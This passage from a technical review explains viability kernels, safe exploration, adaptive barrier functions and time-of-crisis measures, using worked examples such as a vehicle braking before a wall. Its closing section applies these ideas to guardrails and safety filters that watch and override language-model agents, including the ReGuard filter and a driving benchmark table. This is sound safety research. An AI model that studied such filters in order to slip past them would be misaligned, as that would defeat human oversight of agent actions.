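where L is the greatest rate of change and h is the required level. Readings are noisy, so the algorithm gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby measurements to produce an estimate and a margin of error for every point.

Before the learner enters a new state, the algorithm checks that the state is safe, that the learner can reach it from the known safe set, and that a safe path leads back. It then looks for places where a measurement might enlarge the safe set and sends the learner to the one with the greatest uncertainty.

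The requirement to return is stricter than viability. It would keep the hovering spaceship out of state 3, for example, which is viable but has no way back. But a return path is finite, so it is easier to check than an endless future. If the learner can stay in the known set forever, any state with a safe path back to that set must be viable.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the learner never enters an unsafe state, even while it is learning. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds essentially every state it can safely reach. Some safe states may remain out of reach. For example, if a strip of thin ice crosses the lake, the explorer will never reach the thick ice beyond it.

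The smoothness assumption is hard to justify from the learner's own data. A warm spring could thin the ice abruptly just beyond the last reading, and none of the readings so far would reveal it. The limit L therefore has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how ice forms.

In a simulation of a small area of Mars, the rover explored more than 80 per cent of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe climb. However, Turchetta and colleagues used a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is less cautious than their theorem requires. They also had to tune the statistical model to get both safety and adequate exploration, which a real rover could not safely do by trial and error.

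### Learning how wrong the model is

Fisac and colleagues start with an approximate model and learn its errors. They write the dynamics as

x′(t) = f(x, u, d(x)),

where f is known and d(x) is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. It stands for everything the model leaves out, such as the effect of air close to the ground. A Gaussian process estimates d(x) from flight data and supplies a range that should contain it. A Hamilton–Jacobi calculation then treats every value in this range as possible and finds the robust kernel, which a least restrictive filter enforces.

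Learning about the vehicle's brakes changes its safe set. When the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², the maximum safe speed 50 metres from the wall was 20 m/s. If tests far from the wall show that the brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s², that speed rises to about 24.5 m/s, and the learner can explore speeds that the filter previously blocked.

More data will usually enlarge the safe set like this, as *A Learnable Safety Measure* remarks, but it can also shrink it. If the tests show that the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s², the limit at 50 metres falls to about 17.3 metres per second. A vehicle already travelling there at 19 metres per second might already be unable to stop in time. A cautious initial estimate therefore matters even for a system that will soon have better information.

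The filter also monitors the model for signs that it is becoming unreliable, to guard against a bad initial estimate. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the disturbance is strictly inside its predicted range and both change smoothly with the state, the disturbance will stay inside for at least a short time. The closer it is to the limit of the range, the shorter this time may be. When confidence in the model falls too far, the filter imposes the safe action even if the system is still well inside the computed kernel.

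The researchers tested the method on a small quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It never crashed, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass and the learning algorithm began with no useful policy. They then switched on a fan, creating a disturbance the quadrotor had not encountered before. The quadrotor moved away from the affected region when it used the reliability check, but could hit the ground without it, even though its safety policy allowed for disturbances.

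The guarantee holds during learning with high probability, as long as the estimated range contains the true disturbance where it matters. The fan experiment is persuasive because it tests what happens when that condition fails. But the Gaussian process and the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation both require a great deal of computation as the number of state variables grows, so the method is practical mainly for small systems or ones that engineers can divide into small parts.

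### Measuring how many viable actions remain

*A Learnable Safety Measure* uses no model of the dynamics and accepts some failures. Its safety measure, Λ(x), is the quantity of viable actions in state x. If actions are discrete, Λ(x) is the number of viable ones, so the spaceship has Λ(3) = 1 and Λ(4) = 0. If actions are continuous, Λ(x) is the size of the viable part of their range.

Suppose the driver of the vehicle can choose any acceleration between −8 and 4 m/s² and holds it for half a second. At 50 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, every choice is viable, so Λ is 12. At 24 metres per second it is about 9.2, and at 26 it is about 4.9. At 28.3, only full braking is viable, and because a single point has no length, Λ is zero, as it is in a doomed state. Apart from such edge cases, the measure distinguishes viable states from doomed ones and shows how much choice the agent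 has left.

The learner estimates a value for each pair of state and action, equal to Λ of the state that the action leads to. After taking action u in state x and arriving in x′, it uses this target:

- 0 if x′ is a failure
- the current estimate of Λ(x′) otherwise.

The learner estimates Λ(x′) by adding up the actions at x′ that it currently considers viable. It therefore works backwards from failure, first discovering which states always lead straight to failure, then which states always lead to those. The viability kernel algorithm removes states in rounds in much the same way, but the learner has to make these discoveries by trying the actions.

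If every state-action pair comes up infinitely often, the estimates for all fatal actions converge to zero. To get the viable actions right as well, the learner has to start with estimates that are too high. Crashes correct estimates that are too high, but estimates that are too low can persist, because a learner that wrongly rates a viable state as hopeless also rates every action leading to it as hopeless.

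Optimism helps the estimates but is dangerous when choosing actions, so the algorithm uses two sets of actions. It calculates Λ from the optimistic set, which contains actions with a reasonable chance of being viable. The learner chooses from the cautious set, which contains actions likely to leave a comfortable number of viable options. It picks the action in this set whose value is most uncertain, to learn as much as possible. If the cautious set is empty, it takes the action that seems safest. After a failure, the experimenter resets the system.

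The first test, a continuous version of the spaceship example, started from a deliberately bad estimate. The algorithm came close to the true set after 250 samples, of which about 20 (8 per cent) were crashes. The second test used a simple model of a runner, a mass on a springy leg, in which the learner chose the angle of the leg before each landing. The learner had found most of the viable set after 500 samples, of which about 40 (again 8 per cent) were failures.

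The runner showed why a graded measure is useful. Along most of the boundary, Λ shrank gradually, so the learner could infer, with few or no failures, where the viable set ended. Most failures occurred at an edge where Λ dropped abruptly, violating the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption.

The method does not guarantee safety until its estimates have converged. The practical version, which chooses actions cautiously, also lacks the proof that the estimates will converge to the exact measure. Forty falls may be acceptable for a small legged robot but would be far too many for a passenger vehicle. The paper recommends the method only when failures are "costly but not critical".

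### Mistakes that a filter can afford

A learner may not need to find the whole viable set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers a filter for a controller with a fixed intended policy. In each state, the filter selects the action nearest to the intended one from those estimated to be viable. Misclassifying an action matters only if it changes which action the filter selects.

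The critical set contains the fatal actions that are at least as close to the intended action as the nearest viable one. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 26 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, and the driver wants to coast. The nearest viable action is to brake at about 3.1 m/s². Weaker braking is fatal and critical, and so is any acceleration up to 3.1 m/s². Accelerating at 4 m/s² is also fatal but not critical, because the filter would never choose it, even if it were misclassified as viable. Braking at 3.1 m/s² is closer to coasting.

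Massiani and colleagues prove that a filter makes the best viable choice in every state of the kernel if its set of permitted actions includes the best viable action in each state and excludes the whole critical set. The set can otherwise leave out viable actions that the filter does not need and include fatal ones that the filter would never pick.

This makes exploration simpler because the learner can follow the filtered policy without trying other actions to gain information. If the filter still permits a critical action, the learner will eventually take it and discover the mistake, which may mean crashing.

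They tested this on the continuous spaceship, with an intended policy that reduced thrust in proportion to height. They ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps each. After 196 samples, the learned policy differed from the best viable one by 2 per cent of the range of possible actions on average, and by at most 10 per cent. The estimated set was 43 per cent smaller than the true viable set, but most of the missing part did not affect this policy.

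The ship failed four times, the last time in the fifteenth episode. These failures made up only about 2 per cent of the samples, but they occurred in one episode out of five. The theorem describes the learner's final filter and does not guarantee safety during learning.

When the intended policy chose actions at random, almost the whole viable set became relevant. After 197 samples, the estimate was only 9 per cent too small. A reinforcement learner lies between these cases, because its policy changes as it improves and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues leave open how many samples such a learner would need. For now, the saving is clearest for a controller with a fixed policy.

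### Practising in a learned model

Methods from 2026 apply these ideas to larger systems. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) let the learner fail in a model it has built from data. The model consists of seven neural networks that predict the next state. Their predictions agree where they have had enough training data and tend to diverge elsewhere, so the method relies on the model only where the disagreement is small.

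A second learner trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. At each step, the filter divides the available actions into permitted and forbidden ones. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each step that stays both safe and within the trusted region. Leaving that region incurs the same penalty as an actual failure, 100 points in the experiments, so the filter learns to avoid states where the model can't be trusted. A small additional penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

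The task policy then acts in the real environment under this filter. The data it collects improve the model, so the trusted region grows and the next filter can permit more actions. Each round begins by retraining the model, then produces a new filter and a new task policy.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six actions had to move forward without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. A walker that pushes off too hard can't avoid failure once it leaves the ground, so the filter has to act before the jump. The method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with the alternatives, which included an agent with an expected-cost budget. In the cart task, no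 run had more than one failure.

These counts leave out the initial data. The first model needed 30,000 steps of experience for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, collected by controllers that had no safety constraints and chose every second action at random. The comparison is still reasonable, because the other methods also received this much experience before the counting began. But someone training a real walker from scratch would also have to count the failures from those four million steps, unless suitable records already existed. Eisele and colleagues accept the need for prior knowledge and call safety without it an ill-defined problem.

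The method offers no formal guarantee for the real environment, during or after learning. Its definition of viability already allows a small probability of failure within a finite horizon, and the filter is only as reliable as the model. In the parts of the cart task the researchers checked, the trusted region always lay within the region where the model was accurate. The cart results are strong evidence that the method makes learning safer once a good initial model exists. With the walker, performance was good from the start but then stopped improving, which suggests that the trusted region is harder to expand when there are many variables.

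### Learning the kernel from recorded data

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train their learner on a fixed collection of recorded steps, so it never explores during training. It follows the same rounds as the viability kernel algorithm, which produce a nested series of sets, one for each number of steps the system can stay safe.

The learner cannot try every action, so it relies on recorded ones. In each round, it labels a recorded step as a success if the step caused no violation and ended in the previous round's set. A neural network then estimates how often the recorded behaviour succeeds from each state. In the experiments, a state stayed in the set if this estimate was at least 10 per cent. One good action is enough to make a state viable, so requiring a majority of successes would remove many viable states.

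Wrongly removing a state is a serious error because the state can never return and its loss may cause the removal of others that depend on it. The method therefore protects any recorded state from which the system stayed safe for the required number of steps. It can still remove a wrongly kept state in a later round.

If the true sets were known exactly, they would shrink to the viability kernel under mild mathematical conditions. For learned sets, Wang and Zhang assume deterministic dynamics and consider a region of safe states where the recorded behaviour always has at least probability α of taking a safe step that stays in the region. They also prove that if the network's errors are small enough compared with α and the 10 per cent threshold, the learned sets will contain this region, and after k rounds they will include no state from which failure within k steps is unavoidable. With unlimited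 rounds, every remaining state is viable.

This guarantee applies to the finished set, since the learner takes no risks during training. It requires the limit on the network's errors to hold in every state still under consideration, which tests on a sample of states can make plausible but cannot prove. The finished set may also leave out viable states that the recorded behaviour seldom kept safe.

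Wang and Zhang compared the learned set with an accurate numerical solution for a car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a round obstacle by steering alone. The two sets shared 99.3 per cent of the states that were in either set. The method wrongly accepted 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states and wrongly rejected 0.62 per cent of the viable ones. An earlier method that learned from the same data had an overlap of only 94.5 per cent, but all its errors were rejections of viable states. The earlier method's set could therefore be the better choice for a system in which one failure is final.

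They then used the method in 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. The task policy imitates the best low-cost recorded runs, and a network checks each action it proposes. If the action fails the check, the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, even if that one also fails. The method kept the average cost within the limit in all 17 tasks and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods compared. Its cost was zero to two decimal places in five tasks. Some violations remained in the other twelve, so the method falls short of viability, although the result is very good for an expected-cost budget.

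## Strict invariance against continued adaptation

Once an agent knows its bounds, it has to stay inside them, and this may seem to stop it from adapting. To adapt, an agent must behave in ways it has not tried before, and the effects of new behaviour are uncertain. A strictly invariant set rules out actions with uncertain effects, because they might take the agent outside it. On this argument, an agent confined to such a set cannot adapt, and it will do badly or fail when its surroundings change.

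The argument conflates three kinds of adaptation. An agent can change its behaviour while the kernel stays the same. It can also change its beliefs about where the kernel lies, and those beliefs may be wrong or go out of date. Finally, someone can change the constraint set K itself. Strict invariance hardly restricts changes in behaviour, but changes to the agent's beliefs or to K can put the agent in real danger.

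### Uncertain effects that are all safe

An agent can be unsure which viable action will earn the most reward without being less safe. It can also be unsure of the next state, as long as every possible next state is in the robust kernel.

Suppose the driver of the vehicle knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 8 m/s², and wants to find out more. At 80 metres from the wall and 24.5 m/s, the driver brakes as hard as possible. The vehicle will travel between 37.5 and 75 metres before stopping. The driver cannot predict the exact distance, so observing it gives new information about the brakes. Strict invariance permits this experiment because the vehicle stops before the wall in every possible case.

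Strict invariance does conflict with continued adaptation when the agent's initial knowledge leaves it no room to experiment. If the brakes might not work at all, the vehicle is certified safe only at rest, where it cannot learn how well they work. If the brakes are known to deliver at least 0.1 m/s², the vehicle can begin to learn. It may travel at about 3 metres per second when it is 50 metres from the wall, test the brakes at that speed, and use the result to justify a higher one. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, notes that worst-case methods can fail to certify any action even when a safe one exists. The conflict also arises when the only informative trial might be fatal, as with the strip of thin ice across the frozen lake.

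### A learned permission that becomes fatal

In the earlier example, tests showed that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², and the driver raised the speed limit at 50 metres before the wall to about 24.5 m/s, up from 20 m/s. Suppose the road then ices over and braking falls to 4 m/s². Stopping from 24.5 m/s now takes 75 metres. A vehicle travelling at the new limit 50 metres from the wall will hit it at about 14 m/s, even if the driver brakes fully from that point.

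The driver was able to adapt under strict invariance, but adapting removed the protection that the original limit would have given, since it allowed for braking of 4. The driver drew the wrong conclusion from the tests. If braking strength is a fixed but unknown number, a test can rule out 4 permanently. But if it is a disturbance that can take any value in the range at any time, it could still be 4 tomorrow, even after a thousand results of 6 or more.

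Learning only before the vehicle goes into service would not solve the problem. Schoellig and colleagues concentrate on methods that typically separate data collection and learning from operation. But a lower bound on braking of 6 m/s² is just as wrong on ice if engineers set it in the factory as if the vehicle learned it that morning. The driver could keep the original limit of 20 metres per second, but would then drive 18 per cent slower than necessary on every dry day. Even that limit covers only the conditions the driver thought of. If ice cuts braking to 3 m/s², stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 67 metres.

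### Barrier functions that adapt

An adaptive barrier function lets a safety filter correct its model while the machine is running. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, introduced the method for systems with unknown but constant parameters. Their simplest example has one state x and an unknown push θ, so x changes at the rate θ + u. Let h(x) be the safety margin and g(x) its slope. If θ̂ is the filter's estimate of the push and e = θ − θ̂ is the error, the margin changes at the rate

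g(x)(θ̂ + u) + g(x)e.

The filter can compute all of this except g(x)e, because it does not know e. Taylor and Ames therefore protect a smaller quantity,

H = h(x) − e²/(2γ),

where γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation. They change the estimate θ̂ at the rate −γg(x). The term e²/(2γ) then changes at the rate g(x)e, which cancels the unknown part. H changes at the rate g(x)(θ̂ + u), and the filter can choose u to keep this at zero or above. If H is not negative at the start, it never becomes negative, so h(x) is always at least e²/(2γ).

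This rule moves the estimate towards values that make the present state look more dangerous. It does not use prediction errors, and the estimate may never approach the true value. The filter needs a limit c on the initial error, and γ must be at least c²/(2h(x₀)), where x₀ is the starting state. A system that starts close to the edge or with a poor estimate therefore has to adapt faster.

The ordinary barrier condition, which lets the margin fall gradually, is not safe here. The rate of fall it allows depends on h, but the filter has to protect H, which is smaller and which it cannot compute. When H reaches zero, h may still be positive, so the condition would let H keep falling. In an example where x must stay between −1 and 1, Taylor and Ames prove that a controller with this relaxed condition settles into a cycle that repeatedly leaves the safe range.

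The strict version is very restrictive. If applied to the vehicle's spare distance, it would force a moving vehicle to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall, because any gentler braking uses up some of that distance. Taylor and Ames reduce the problem by making h constant except near the boundary. In their simulation, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. The filter kept the required distance even though the friction estimates were ten times too high at the start.

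Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, found that this adjustment can make the controls oscillate rapidly as the constraint switches on and off. They replace H with its worst case, h − c²/(2γ), where c is now the largest error still possible. The filter can compute this quantity, which is never greater than H. It can therefore safely let the margin fall, as long as the rate of fall reaches zero when h = c²/(2γ), so the system can move right up to the edge of this tightened set.

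Doubling the adaptation gain γ halves the amount of tightening, while halving the possible error cuts it to a quarter. Lopez and colleagues prefer to reduce the error, since very fast adaptation causes well-known problems in practice. They keep a set of possible parameter values and discard those that don't fit new measurements to within a chosen tolerance. Because this set can only shrink, the permitted region can only grow, and they prove that the system stays safe as the region grows.

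In one test, a simulated aircraft had to fly a half loop without pitching faster than 50 degrees per second. With the extra data, it reached 97.9 per cent of the permitted rate, and the ranges for its two unknown aerodynamic parameters shrank by 63.0 and 90.5 per cent. When the aircraft had to pitch gently up and down by 20 degrees, the ranges shrank by only 16.5 and 77.3 per cent, because this motion was less informative. The argument that adaptation needs new behaviour is therefore partly right, since an agent can learn from routine behaviour but may learn much less.

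For the vehicle, the effect of the control itself is unknown, since the driver does not know how much braking the pedal will produce. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022) cover this case in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*. Their method also shrinks the set of possible parameters during operation while guaranteeing safety. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) allows for bounded disturbances as well as unknown parameters.

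Kamaldar's method adapts faster when the system is near the safety boundary, where a separate estimator may be too slow to correct an error. It divides the safety part of the update by h(1 + h), which makes that part about 18 times as strong at h = 0.1 as at h = 1. In simulations of a car, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate, the method kept them safe and recovered the performance that worst-case filters lose.

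These methods would not have saved the vehicle on ice, because Taylor and Ames, Lopez and colleagues and Kamaldar all assume that the unknown parameters are constant. Kamaldar suggests treating slow changes as a small extra disturbance and leaves a method designed for them to future work. A sudden change can contradict what the filter has learned. Suppose tests on the dry road narrow the possible braking strength to between 6 and 8, and a measurement on ice puts it between 3 and 5. No value fits both ranges, so the set of possible values is empty. This proves that the strength was not constant, but a driver who discovers this only when braking at 50 metres and 24.5 metres per second can no longer stop in time.

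### Keeping a margin for change

An adaptive filter can survive a sudden change if it has enough margin when the change occurs. Taylor and Ames's theorem can be applied again from the moment after the parameter jumps. If the error is at most c and h is at least c²/(2γ) at that moment, the system stays safe. A designer who can bound the size of the jump can therefore reserve this margin in advance.

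A smaller margin may be enough if we know how fast conditions can change. Suppose the vehicle's brakes can slow it by 6 m/s² now, and that this deceleration can fall by at most 0.5 m/s² each second and never below 4. In the worst case, it starts falling immediately and reaches 4 after four seconds. A driver who begins braking fully at 50 metres can then stop from about 22.9 metres per second, which is faster than the original limit of 20 but slower than the 24.5 that the tests seemed to justify.

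Under these assumptions, brake test results also go out of date. Four seconds after the last test, the driver must assume that braking may have fallen to 4 and must return to the lower limit. Frequent tests keep the limit higher, but each one slows the vehicle. The designer also has to know how quickly a road can freeze, which no number of tests on dry roads will show.

### Rewarding varied action

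A learner can also acquire a margin without anyone telling it what might change. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for varied action, mainly to encourage exploration. They measure variety by the entropy of the policy in each state. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum of ln n when the policy chooses among n actions with equal probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied the effect of this bonus when failure carries a penalty. Their agent maximises

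expected discounted reward + τ × expected discounted entropy,

minus the expected penalties. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets the value of variety.

A policy that avoids fatal actions can randomize only among the viable ones. Its maximum entropy is about 1.39 nats with four viable actions, 1.10 with three, and zero with one. The entropy bonus adds up over time, so the agent gains by avoiding states with few viable actions and states that tend to lead to them.

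The safety measure from *A Learnable Safety Measure* counts the viable actions in a single state. Massiani and colleagues show that summing the logarithm of this measure along the agent's path can be a misleading substitute for the entropy bonus. A path scores well for passing through a state with many viable actions, even if most of them lead to states with hardly any. The entropy bonus avoids this because it rewards only the variety of actions that the policy actually uses, so the agent also ends up in the states those actions lead to.

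The bonus also makes strict safety impossible, because the best policy under it gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, whatever the penalty. For finite systems with deterministic dynamics, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer likes. Above some finite penalty, the most probable action in every viable state is safe. A designer can therefore train the agent with the bonus and afterwards have it always take the most probable action, though the agent still sometimes tries fatal actions during training.

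The first test used a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent started in the bottom-left corner and lost one point per step until it reached the right-hand column. Massiani and colleagues first removed the moves that led over the cliff, so the squares beside it offered three actions instead of four. The agent's most likely path ran close to the cliff at low temperatures, but was longer and stayed farther from the cliff at higher ones. When the agent received only the entropy bonus and started on the left, its most likely path led to the top-left corner, and it never reached the target.

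They then restored the dangerous moves and penalised falling. Any fixed penalty stopped working at a high enough temperature. The set-up made this worse, because an agent at the bottom of the cliff could still choose among four actions, so it kept collecting the full bonus even though every action left it there. In the other two tests, failure ended the episode, and losing the bonus acted as an extra penalty that grew with the temperature.

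In the second test, the agent had to balance a pendulum. It earned more reward the closer the pendulum was to 40 degrees from upright, but its motor was too weak to hold the pendulum there. The agent failed if the pendulum tilted by 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and earned less reward. Massiani and colleagues then added random disturbances to the actions, which were absent in training. When the disturbances were as large as half the maximum action, agents trained at a temperature of τ = 0.1 avoided failure in 16 per cent of episodes, while those trained at τ = 0.5 avoided it in essentially all.

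The third test used a simulated one-legged hopper, rewarded for moving forward and staying upright. With disturbances of up to half the maximum action, the success rate was 31 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 92 per cent at τ = 0.8, but the hopper moved more slowly at the higher temperature. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a hopper that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright, even though it had many other viable actions. More variety did not always make the hopper safer, either. At τ = 1.0, it failed in 11 per cent of episodes even without disturbances, and results differed greatly between training runs.

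These experiments are good evidence that the bonus can create a margin against disturbances the agent did not encounter in training. But no theorem gives the size of that margin, and the tests disturbed only the agent's actions, without changing the dynamics as ice would. The same bonus would probably make the vehicle's driver approach the wall more slowly, but how much more slowly would depend on the temperature the designer chose, which is unrelated to how slippery the road can become.

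### Changing only when viability requires it

Under Aubin's inertia principle, the agent changes its controls only when viability is at stake, which is the opposite of rewarding variety. *Heavy Viable Trajectories of Controlled Systems* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1984) defines a heavy path as one on which, at every moment, the controls change at the lowest rate that keeps the state viable. *Slow and Heavy Viable Trajectories of Controlled Problems* (Aubin, 1984) contrasts this with a slow path, which uses the smallest viable control. A driver already braking at 2 m/s² would keep braking at that rate on a heavy path, but on a slow path would release the brakes for as long as coasting was viable.

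If the controls can change instantly, a driver following the inertia principle behaves like a filter that acts only at the boundary. With brakes that decelerate the car at 8 m/s², the driver coasts at 20 m/s until 25 metres from the wall before braking. Real controls take time to change, so one can make the current action part of the state, limit how fast it can change, and find the viability kernel of the enlarged system. *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1989) uses viability kernels to prove that viable solutions exist when the controls have to change continuously.

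Suppose braking can build up by at most 8 m/s² each second. The vehicle travels about 18.7 metres and slows to 16 m/s before the brakes reach full strength, then needs another 16 metres to stop. The driver must therefore start braking about 34.7 metres from the wall instead of 25.

A learner could apply the same principle to its whole policy, keeping one that works until it threatens viability. This would limit how often the learner exposed itself to unknown effects. It would also preserve a mediocre policy indefinitely and could delay the discovery of hazards, just as a driver who brakes only when necessary may not discover ice until he needs to stop. Aubin observed that large social, economic and biological systems seem to follow heavy paths. Even if he was right about how those systems behave, that gives engineers little reason to build a learning machine the same way.

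### Constraint sets that move

The constraint set K can change too, for example when a lane narrows or a speed limit drops. The ice, by contrast, changed what the vehicle could do but left K the same. Viability theory describes a set that changes over time as a tube with a cross-section for each moment. *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem* (Aubin, 1987) uses such tubes as bridges from an initial set to a target.

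Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, build a moving barrier from a fixed one. If b(x) ≥ 0 describes the original safe set, b(x) + λ(t) ≥ 0 describes the set at time t. Raising λ enlarges the set and lowering it shrinks the set. If ḃ and λ̇ are the rates at which b and λ change, the filter requires

ḃ + λ̇ ≥ −α(b + λ),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Near the edge, b has to rise about as fast as λ falls, so the set can shrink only as quickly as the machine can respond. A car that can move sideways at one metre per second can keep clear of a lane edge that closes in at half a metre per second, but it cannot indefinitely keep clear of one that closes in at two. Engineers need to compute b only once. They can change the schedule for λ afterwards without designing a new barrier, as long as it respects the limit on its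 rate.

The method works only if the system can increase b when it is somewhat below zero. The vehicle's spare distance does not meet this requirement, because no action can increase it. If the wall moves toward the parked vehicle, even slowly, the vehicle cannot back away because it has no reverse gear, so the driver has to reserve in advance the whole distance the wall might cover.

Wiltz and Dimarogonas allow the safe set to change abruptly only when it grows, because every state that was already safe remains safe. If a speed limit drops from 30 to 20 metres per second without warning, a driver travelling at 30 cannot avoid breaking it. Braking at 8 m/s², the driver would need about 31 metres' notice. Unlike new permissions, new restrictions may therefore need a transition period. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025)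 combines a moving safe set with adaptation to unknown parameters.

### Limiting the time outside the bounds

Strict invariance forbids even the briefest departure from K. When the system can recover, the designer may prefer to limit how long it spends outside. Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1998), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, define the minimal time of crisis as

C(x₀) = the smallest total time outside K on any path that starts at x₀.

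The time of crisis is zero for every state in the viability kernel. For a state outside the kernel, it may be a few minutes, or infinite if the system can never return to K for good.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre prove that finding the time of crisis is a viability problem with one more variable. The new variable acts as an allowance that falls by one second for each second the system spends outside K, stays constant while the system is inside, and must never drop below zero. The time of crisis is the smallest initial allowance with which the system can meet this requirement. A limited tolerance for violations is therefore a strict constraint on a larger system. The extra variable increases the computation needed to find the kernel on a grid.

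Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, instead use optimal control to look for the best path. Standard conditions for an optimal path do not apply directly, because the cost jumps from zero to one at the boundary of K. Bayen and Pfeiffer make standard methods applicable by rescaling time so that each boundary crossing happens at a fixed moment. They assume that the best path crosses the boundary only finitely many times and never grazes it.

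The total time a system spends outside K does not show when it returns to K for good. If a motor overheats for three minutes, runs within its temperature limit for seven, and then overheats for another two, it has spent five minutes outside K but returns for good only at minute 12. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) uses the time of this final return, the recovery time. It defines a resilient strategy as one that eventually brings the system back to acceptable states and keeps it there, for every shock in a chosen set.

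Both measures ignore how far the system strays. A minute at one degree above the motor's limit counts the same as a minute at a hundred degrees above, which might destroy it. A designer can handle this with two limits, much like Ashby's inner and outer boundaries. The motor could have a time allowance for exceeding its normal temperature and a strict viability constraint at the temperature that would ruin it. A learner could then try a doubtful policy, let the motor run hot for a few minutes and go back to the old policy, provided it stayed in the kernel of the strict constraint. For the vehicle at the wall, no finite allowance would help, because a crashed vehicle stays outside K forever.

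## Viability methods for language-model agents

A vehicle's state is a short list of numbers, and it is easy to tell whether the vehicle has hit a wall. An agent built on a language model is harder to describe. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as clicking a button or deleting a file. The usual safeguard, a guardrail, classifies the text and refuses anything that looks harmful. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that guardrails often judge one step at a time, so they may detect a bad outcome only when the agent is already committed to it. The viability kernel is meant to address this problem, but someone must first specify each part of its definition for a language-model agent.

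### State, failure, dynamics and a way out

A shopping task in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts. An agent has to bring an online cart under $50 before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. Suppose the items cost $40, $30, $25, $20, $20, $18, $16 and $15. Removing the five most expensive leaves $49, so the cart is viable. If the agent removes the $15 item first, the total falls to $169, but the cart is now doomed because removing the four most expensive items still leaves $54.

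The state here is the list of prices and the number of removals left. The total alone is not enough, because another $169 cart might contain a $120 item that the agent could remove. For a more general agent, there are three obvious candidates for the state. The conversation records everything the agent has seen and done, but it keeps growing and rarely repeats. The model's internal representation, the numbers its network computes from the text, can have a fixed size, but it is hard to tell which facts those numbers preserve. The task situation, such as the user's bank balance, is what matters for safety, but the agent may see only part of it.

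Pandya and colleagues combine the last two. They define the safe set over the agent's internal estimates and include an estimate if some policy starting from it keeps the real situation out of the failure set forever. If one estimate fits several real situations, all of them should be safe, as in the robust kernel. But for simplicity, they mostly treat each estimate as standing for a single situation. An agent that has misread a bank balance could then be unable to avoid failure even though its estimate is in the safe set.

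Viability methods define failure by outcomes instead of wording, for example as a balance below the user's monthly cost of living. This works well for money and collisions, but such a limit is much harder to set for misleading advice or a damaged reputation.

The dynamics include everything that responds to the agent, such as websites, files, other programs and people. If the agent only gives advice, the person who receives it chooses the physical action, so a model of the dynamics has to predict what that person will do.

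Finally, the agent must still have an action available that can avert harm. Refusing works when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, but if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act may cause a crash.

### Replacing a harmful action

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter with a learned value function. It scores each action the agent proposes, lets the action through if the score is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest score. They made it by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (2024), on simulated outcomes. The basic training target for the score is

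Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

Here z is the internal estimate, a is the action, and s′ and z′ are the situation and estimate that follow. The margin ℓ is negative in a failure, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. Q approximates the lowest margin the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible after this action. It is a discounted version of the Hamilton–Jacobi value, and the discount lets standard reinforcement learning methods solve for it. The filter works without access to the internals of the agent it protects, so one filter can protect several models.

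In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles. Every half second, the model driving it chose to steer left, right or straight ahead, using only a written description of the scene. For this task, the researchers extended the score to favour reaching the goal as well. They first let each model drive alone and compared its performance with that of a controller that had direct access to the true state.

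| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 22.3% | 72.5% |

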